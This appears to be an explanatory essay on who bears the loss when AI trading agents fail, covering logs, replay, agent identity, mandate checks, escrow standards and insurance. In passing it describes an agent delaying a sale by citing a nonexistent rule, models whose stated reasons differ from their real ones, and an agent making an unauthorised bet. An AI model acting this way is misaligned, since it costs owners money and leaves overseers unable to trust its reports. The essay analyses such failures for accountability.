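Suppose an owner on a platform with this kind of trace tells the agent to sell a token if it falls 20% below the purchase price. The agent has bought 1,000 dollars' worth. At 14:00 the token is down 20%, but the agent doesn't sell until 15:00, when it is down 50%. Leaving out fees, the owner has lost 500 dollars. Of that, 200 dollars is a market loss, because the owner would have lost it even if the agent had sold on time. Responsibility for the other 300 dollars depends on what the trace shows:

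| What the trace shows | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|
| The instruction had expired at noon, or the owner had also written a higher-priority instruction to hold | Owner error |
| The prompt contained the instruction and the right price, but the model waited, citing a rule that didn't exist | Model error |
| The prompt omitted the instruction or gave an hour-old price | Platform fault |
| The model ordered a sale at 14:00, and the checks wrongly rejected it | Platform fault |
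| The model ordered a sale at 14:00, and the checks rightly rejected it because no buyer would pay a price within the owner's slippage limit | Market loss, or owner error if the limit was unrealistic |

Without the trace, all five look the same: the token fell and the agent sold late.

Suppose the owner also triggered an emergency liquidation at 14:20, when the token was down 30%, but the platform didn't carry it out until 15:00. The owner lost 200 of the 300 dollars after giving that command. The platform would have to explain that part of the loss, whatever caused the original delay.

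A model error isn't necessarily the model provider's responsibility, since a developer's badly worded prompt can cause one. Replaying the decision can help show whether the model or the prompt was at fault. Before launch, DXRG replayed saved situations under different prompts, and an investigator could do the same with a single trade. Suppose an agent failed to sell and its saved prompt contained an old price. The investigator could run the prompt 100 times as it was and 100 times with the correct price. If the agent sold 10 times in the first set and 95 times in the second, the old price was probably to blame. This works only while the same version of the model is still available, and a provider may retire it before the case is heard.

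The model's own explanation is weaker evidence. Barton and colleagues describe a separate test in which DXRG recreated live trading situations and rotated the tokens' names across 18,560 model calls. Models picked tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data. So an owner who finds a sensible reason for a bad trade in the trace cannot assume it was the real one.

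### Who keeps the record

On DX Terminal Pro, only the settings and trades were public, and the rest of the trace came from DXRG's own logs. In the disputed sale, an owner could use the public record to prove that the agent sold late, but the evidence of why it sold late would belong to DXRG, the company the owner wanted to sue.

Gong and colleagues found a similar gap when they examined payments on the Base blockchain. An outsider could verify the payer, recipient, amount and time limits of a payment, but not what the payer's institution had authorised, which policy it had applied, or whether the seller had delivered anything.

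A platform that expects a lawsuit has reason to investigate and share less. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of their own negligence. Courts can often order a company to hand over records, and if it destroyed them, may assume they would have hurt its case. But a lawsuit to obtain the logs could easily cost more than 1,710 dollars.

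A hash is a cheap safeguard against later editing. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. If a platform published the hash of each record at the time of the trade, an owner could later detect any alteration. DXRG already linked each model call to a hash of its prompt. Gong and colleagues warn that a published hash doesn't prove that the company left nothing out of the record. Sending owners a full copy of the trace after each trade would be better. A platform that considers its prompt a trade secret could deposit the copy with an independent firm instead.

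When an owner connects an outside agent to a broker, no single company has the whole trace. The AI company has the conversation, and the broker has the orders. To join the two, an investigator needs a way to tell which agent sent which order.

### Know your agent

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their customers are. Gong lists "Know Your Agent", the equivalent for software, among the ways to keep people accountable for what agents do.

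Gong and colleagues propose giving each agent a permanent identifier, a registered purpose, a list of permitted activities and a named person who answers for it. Each running copy would also have its own identity. A transaction's signature shows only which key was used, so if an owner runs three agents with the same key, the signature can't show which of them made a bad trade.

Payment companies are also developing ways to prove what an owner authorised. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two. With Google's Agent Payments Protocol, buyers approve a particular shopping cart if they are present, or a broader mandate with limits if they are away. With Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, the owner signs the limits and the agent later signs the final details of the purchase. The payment network sees the payment details and the shop sees the checkout details, so each can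 check its part without seeing everything.

In the earlier example, where an agent with a 200-dollar limit bought a 900-dollar coffee machine, a network with access to the signed limit could have declined the payment. If it let the payment through, the owner would have much better evidence for a dispute. The signature wouldn't help if the dispute was over whether the limit applied to each purchase or to the total.

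These systems don't yet provide a general way to identify agents. Trout and colleagues note that protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent are designed for use within one organisation and don't verify the identity of agents from different organisations that meet on the open web.

### Checking a mandate before and after a trade

Gong and colleagues proposed authority–inference separation in August 2026. It is the design that stopped all 36 simulated attacks in their test, and it has four steps:

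1. The agent fills in a structured proposal with the exact asset, amount, recipient and route, and a reference to the owner's mandate.
2. The independent program compares the proposal with the mandate, the current policy, the limits and any approvals. It either refuses, with a reason code, or issues a token (here, a digital permit) for that proposal alone.
3. The system that carries out the trade checks the token again.
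4. The software saves the proposal, the decision and the result, along with the versions of the mandate and policy it used.

The trade goes through only if the token is genuine, matches the hash of the proposal, has not expired, and has never been used. Changing even the recipient changes the hash, so the token no longer matches.

Unlike the model, the program always gives the same answer to the same inputs. An auditor can therefore rerun the check on the saved mandate, policy and account data to see whether the program should have approved the trade. The model's reasoning stays in the file as background and can't authorise anything.

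Gong and colleagues also compared the records each design kept across all 48 of their invented cases. Their design saved all 13 items that they said a complete record should contain, compared with seven for a design with checks in the agent's own software and five for an agent with direct access. An auditor could replay every decision under their design and none under the other two. The perfect score is unsurprising, since they chose the 13 items and built the design to save them. A more useful result came from four cases in which a payment went through but the service never arrived. The two simpler designs marked these jobs as complete, while the new one kept them open as unresolved.

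The design would not have stopped the overnight purchases if the mandate had allowed "500 dollars per purchase". The program would have issued twenty valid tokens, and a replay would have confirmed that each was correct. The dispute would at least narrow to whether that limit was a fair translation of the owner's instruction.

If a language model makes that translation, it can misread the instruction. But the mistake would happen before any money moved, and the platform could show the owner the result: "500 dollars per purchase, no limit on the number of purchases". Most owners would notice the problem if they saw that.

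### The Agentic Risk Standard

An owner with a perfect trace still has to claim the money from somebody. In April 2026, Hua and colleagues proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, under which the parties agree on compensation before the agent starts work. The group includes people from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind, Virtuals Protocol and the startup T54 Labs. T54 Labs publishes the standard's code and so has an interest in its adoption.

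For a job such as making slides, the customer risks only the fee, and escrow is enough. This means that a third party holds the fee until somebody has checked the work. For a trade or a currency exchange, the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result, so the standard adds an underwriter, a firm that accepts the risk of failure for a price. Hua and colleagues explain the process with a very small exchange:

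1. A user called Andy tells an assistant program to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars by a deadline. The company that provides the exchange agent asks for a fee of 2 dollars. Both sides sign an agreement that defines success.
2. The assistant puts the 2-dollar fee in escrow.
3. The provider asks for the 10 dollars. The underwriter quotes a premium of 20 cents and requires the provider to lock up 1 dollar as collateral.
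4. Andy pays the premium and the provider locks up the collateral. The system releases the 10 dollars once the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter have approved.
5. The provider exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt, which an evaluator compares with the agreement. If all is well, the provider receives the fee and gets the collateral back.
6. If the job failed in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and files a claim. The provider can lose the collateral, and the underwriter pays for Andy's loss up to the policy's limit.

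If Andy won't pay the premium or the provider won't post the collateral, the job can continue only if Andy explicitly accepts the whole risk.

Suppose the provider loses all 10 dollars. The collateral covers 1 dollar and the underwriter pays the other 9. With a premium of 20 cents, the underwriter breaks even if about 2.2% of such jobs fail. If 5% fail, it loses an average of 25 cents per job. An underwriter therefore has a strong reason to refuse cover for an unreliable agent, and its refusal stops the money from moving unless the owner overrides it.

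Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent that is supposed to exchange 10,000 dollars but loses it all on an unauthorised bet. The standard suits this case well because the task is clear and the bet is obviously not part of it. It is harder to apply to the overnight agent, because the evaluator would face the same ambiguity as a court unless the agreement said how many purchases the owner wanted. An instruction to look for opportunities "while you sleep" is harder still, because the only obvious sign of failure is losing money, and a policy that paid out for that would insure the investment itself.

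#### The simulation

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 separate jobs that required the customer's money in advance. The typical job involved about $55, though a few involved far more. The average chance of failure was 15%, and an uninsured user lost the entire sum if the job failed. Users looked at 100 of the provider's past results and bought cover if it seemed worth the price. Providers became less willing to post collateral as the underwriter demanded more of it, and when they refused, half of the users went ahead without cover.

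The underwriter calculated its premium as:

premium = *p* × (1 − *c*) × *M* × (1 + *λ*)

Here *p* is the estimated chance of failure, *c* the share of the money that collateral covers, *M* the amount of money and *λ* the underwriter's markup. For a 1,000-dollar job with a 10% chance of failure, 20% collateral and a 10% markup, the premium is 88 dollars.

With no markup and perfect estimates of risk, users chose cover for 45% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 61%. But the underwriter ended up 1,412 dollars in debt. With a 10% markup, it finished 3,419 dollars ahead. With a 100% markup, users chose cover for only 13% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 24%.

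Bad risk estimates could ruin the underwriter. When it failed to recognise any of the risk, it charged nothing for cover, users chose cover for 82% of jobs, and it ended up 67,483 dollars in debt. High demand for cover is therefore a poor sign that an underwriter can pay its claims.

The figures for users' losses leave out the premiums they paid, so they overstate how much better off users were. The simulation also simplified the problem in three ways. It revealed the true result of every job, so nobody had to argue about evidence. It assumed that users and providers didn't become more careless once they had cover. It also had each job fail independently, so one bad model update could not ruin thousands of jobs at once. Hua and colleagues say they did not try to match real failure rates, and they call estimating risk the standard's main obstacle.

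### What insurers cover

Conventional insurers have made more progress, although they mostly sell to businesses. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent", meaning it came from older policies that neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would profit from a larger market for insurance for agents, and the colleagues include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali.

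Insurers are now closing that gap by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced forms for January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", a definition that covers any agent built on a language model. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, reports that AIG and W.R. Berkley have sought approval for broad exclusions, some of which bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

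A policy without such an exclusion might not cover the loss either. Cyber insurance mainly covers hacking and data breaches, and nobody hacked the overnight agent. Ropes & Gray considers insurance for errors in technology services more relevant, but not certain to pay, because insurers didn't write it with unpredictable language models in mind. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, which can leave losses that no single policy covers.

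A few insurers have started to cover AI explicitly. Trout and colleagues describe policies for false outputs, leaked data, copyright claims and damage to reputation, with limits of up to $50 million. In 2025, Lloyd's of London introduced a product for losses from AI hallucinations, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC combines insurance with a safety standard and audits in which testers try to make an agent fail, and that it charges less for safer systems.

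The most important exclusion for a trading agent covers losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers adopt it because one such failure could affect thousands of customers. If the developer of the overnight agent had a policy with this exclusion, the insurer might refuse to pay, arguing that the model had misread a clear prompt. The developer would reply that the prompt was unclear, which is a failure of its own software and therefore insured. The insurer could test these claims by rerunning the prompt on the model without the developer's software, but only if the developer had saved the prompt. Trout and colleagues call the exclusion effectively unenforceable without such logs.

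Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a similar dispute between companies, in which the business using an agent blames the developer and the developer says the customer set it up incorrectly. Each company may have a different insurer, which also has reason to blame the other side.

These policies would help the owner of a small brokerage account only indirectly. Liability insurance pays when the insured company is legally responsible, so the owner would still have to prove a claim against the developer. But a small developer is more likely to be able to pay that claim if it has insurance.

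### Carelessness and shared faults

Insurance can make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. As with refunds from suppliers, owners would have less reason to write clear instructions, and a fully insured developer would have less reason to make the agent check. The usual remedy is to leave part of the loss with the insured. If the owner had to bear the first 300 dollars, the insurer would pay 1,410 of the 1,710 dollars, and the owner would still have a reason to write clearly. The provider's collateral in the Agentic Risk Standard has a similar purpose.

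An insurer could also require a hard limit, such as 500 dollars a night, and check the trace to see whether the limit was on. That would be more reliable than asking the customer. Trout and colleagues say that customers often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, and that an annual questionnaire soon goes out of date when agents change every few months. They also cite two surveys that suggest insurers are too optimistic. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

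Shared faults are harder to insure than carelessness. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 owners, each with a 1% chance a year of losing 1,710 dollars. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing 171,000 dollars, and will very rarely get more than 130. An annual premium of 22.23 dollars per owner covers 130 claims.

Now suppose all the agents use one model, and there is a 1% chance each year that an update makes them all fail. The average annual cost is still 171,000 dollars, but the insurer would owe 17.1 million at once, about 77 years' worth of premiums. It would have to hold far more money in reserve, charge more, or refuse to cover this kind of failure.

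The real market is closer to the second case than an insurer would like. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of businesses' AI deployments. The danger is reduced because each company offers several models with different weaknesses, and many developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps most when a model goes offline. If the model keeps running but starts to misread instructions, nothing triggers the switch, so the backup helps less. The backup may also interpret the owner's mandate differently.

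Insurers currently protect themselves with low limits and exclusions for model failures, so an owner's chance of compensation may be worst when thousands of agents fail together. Even a policy that covers such failures may limit what it pays for a single event. With a limit of 5 million dollars, the 10,000 owners would receive 500 dollars each instead of 1,710. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and their customers fought over whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify when losses count as one event, such as when similar errors come from the same faulty data. If a policy treated all losses from the same model update as one event, the insurer would need the model version from each owner's trace to identify them.
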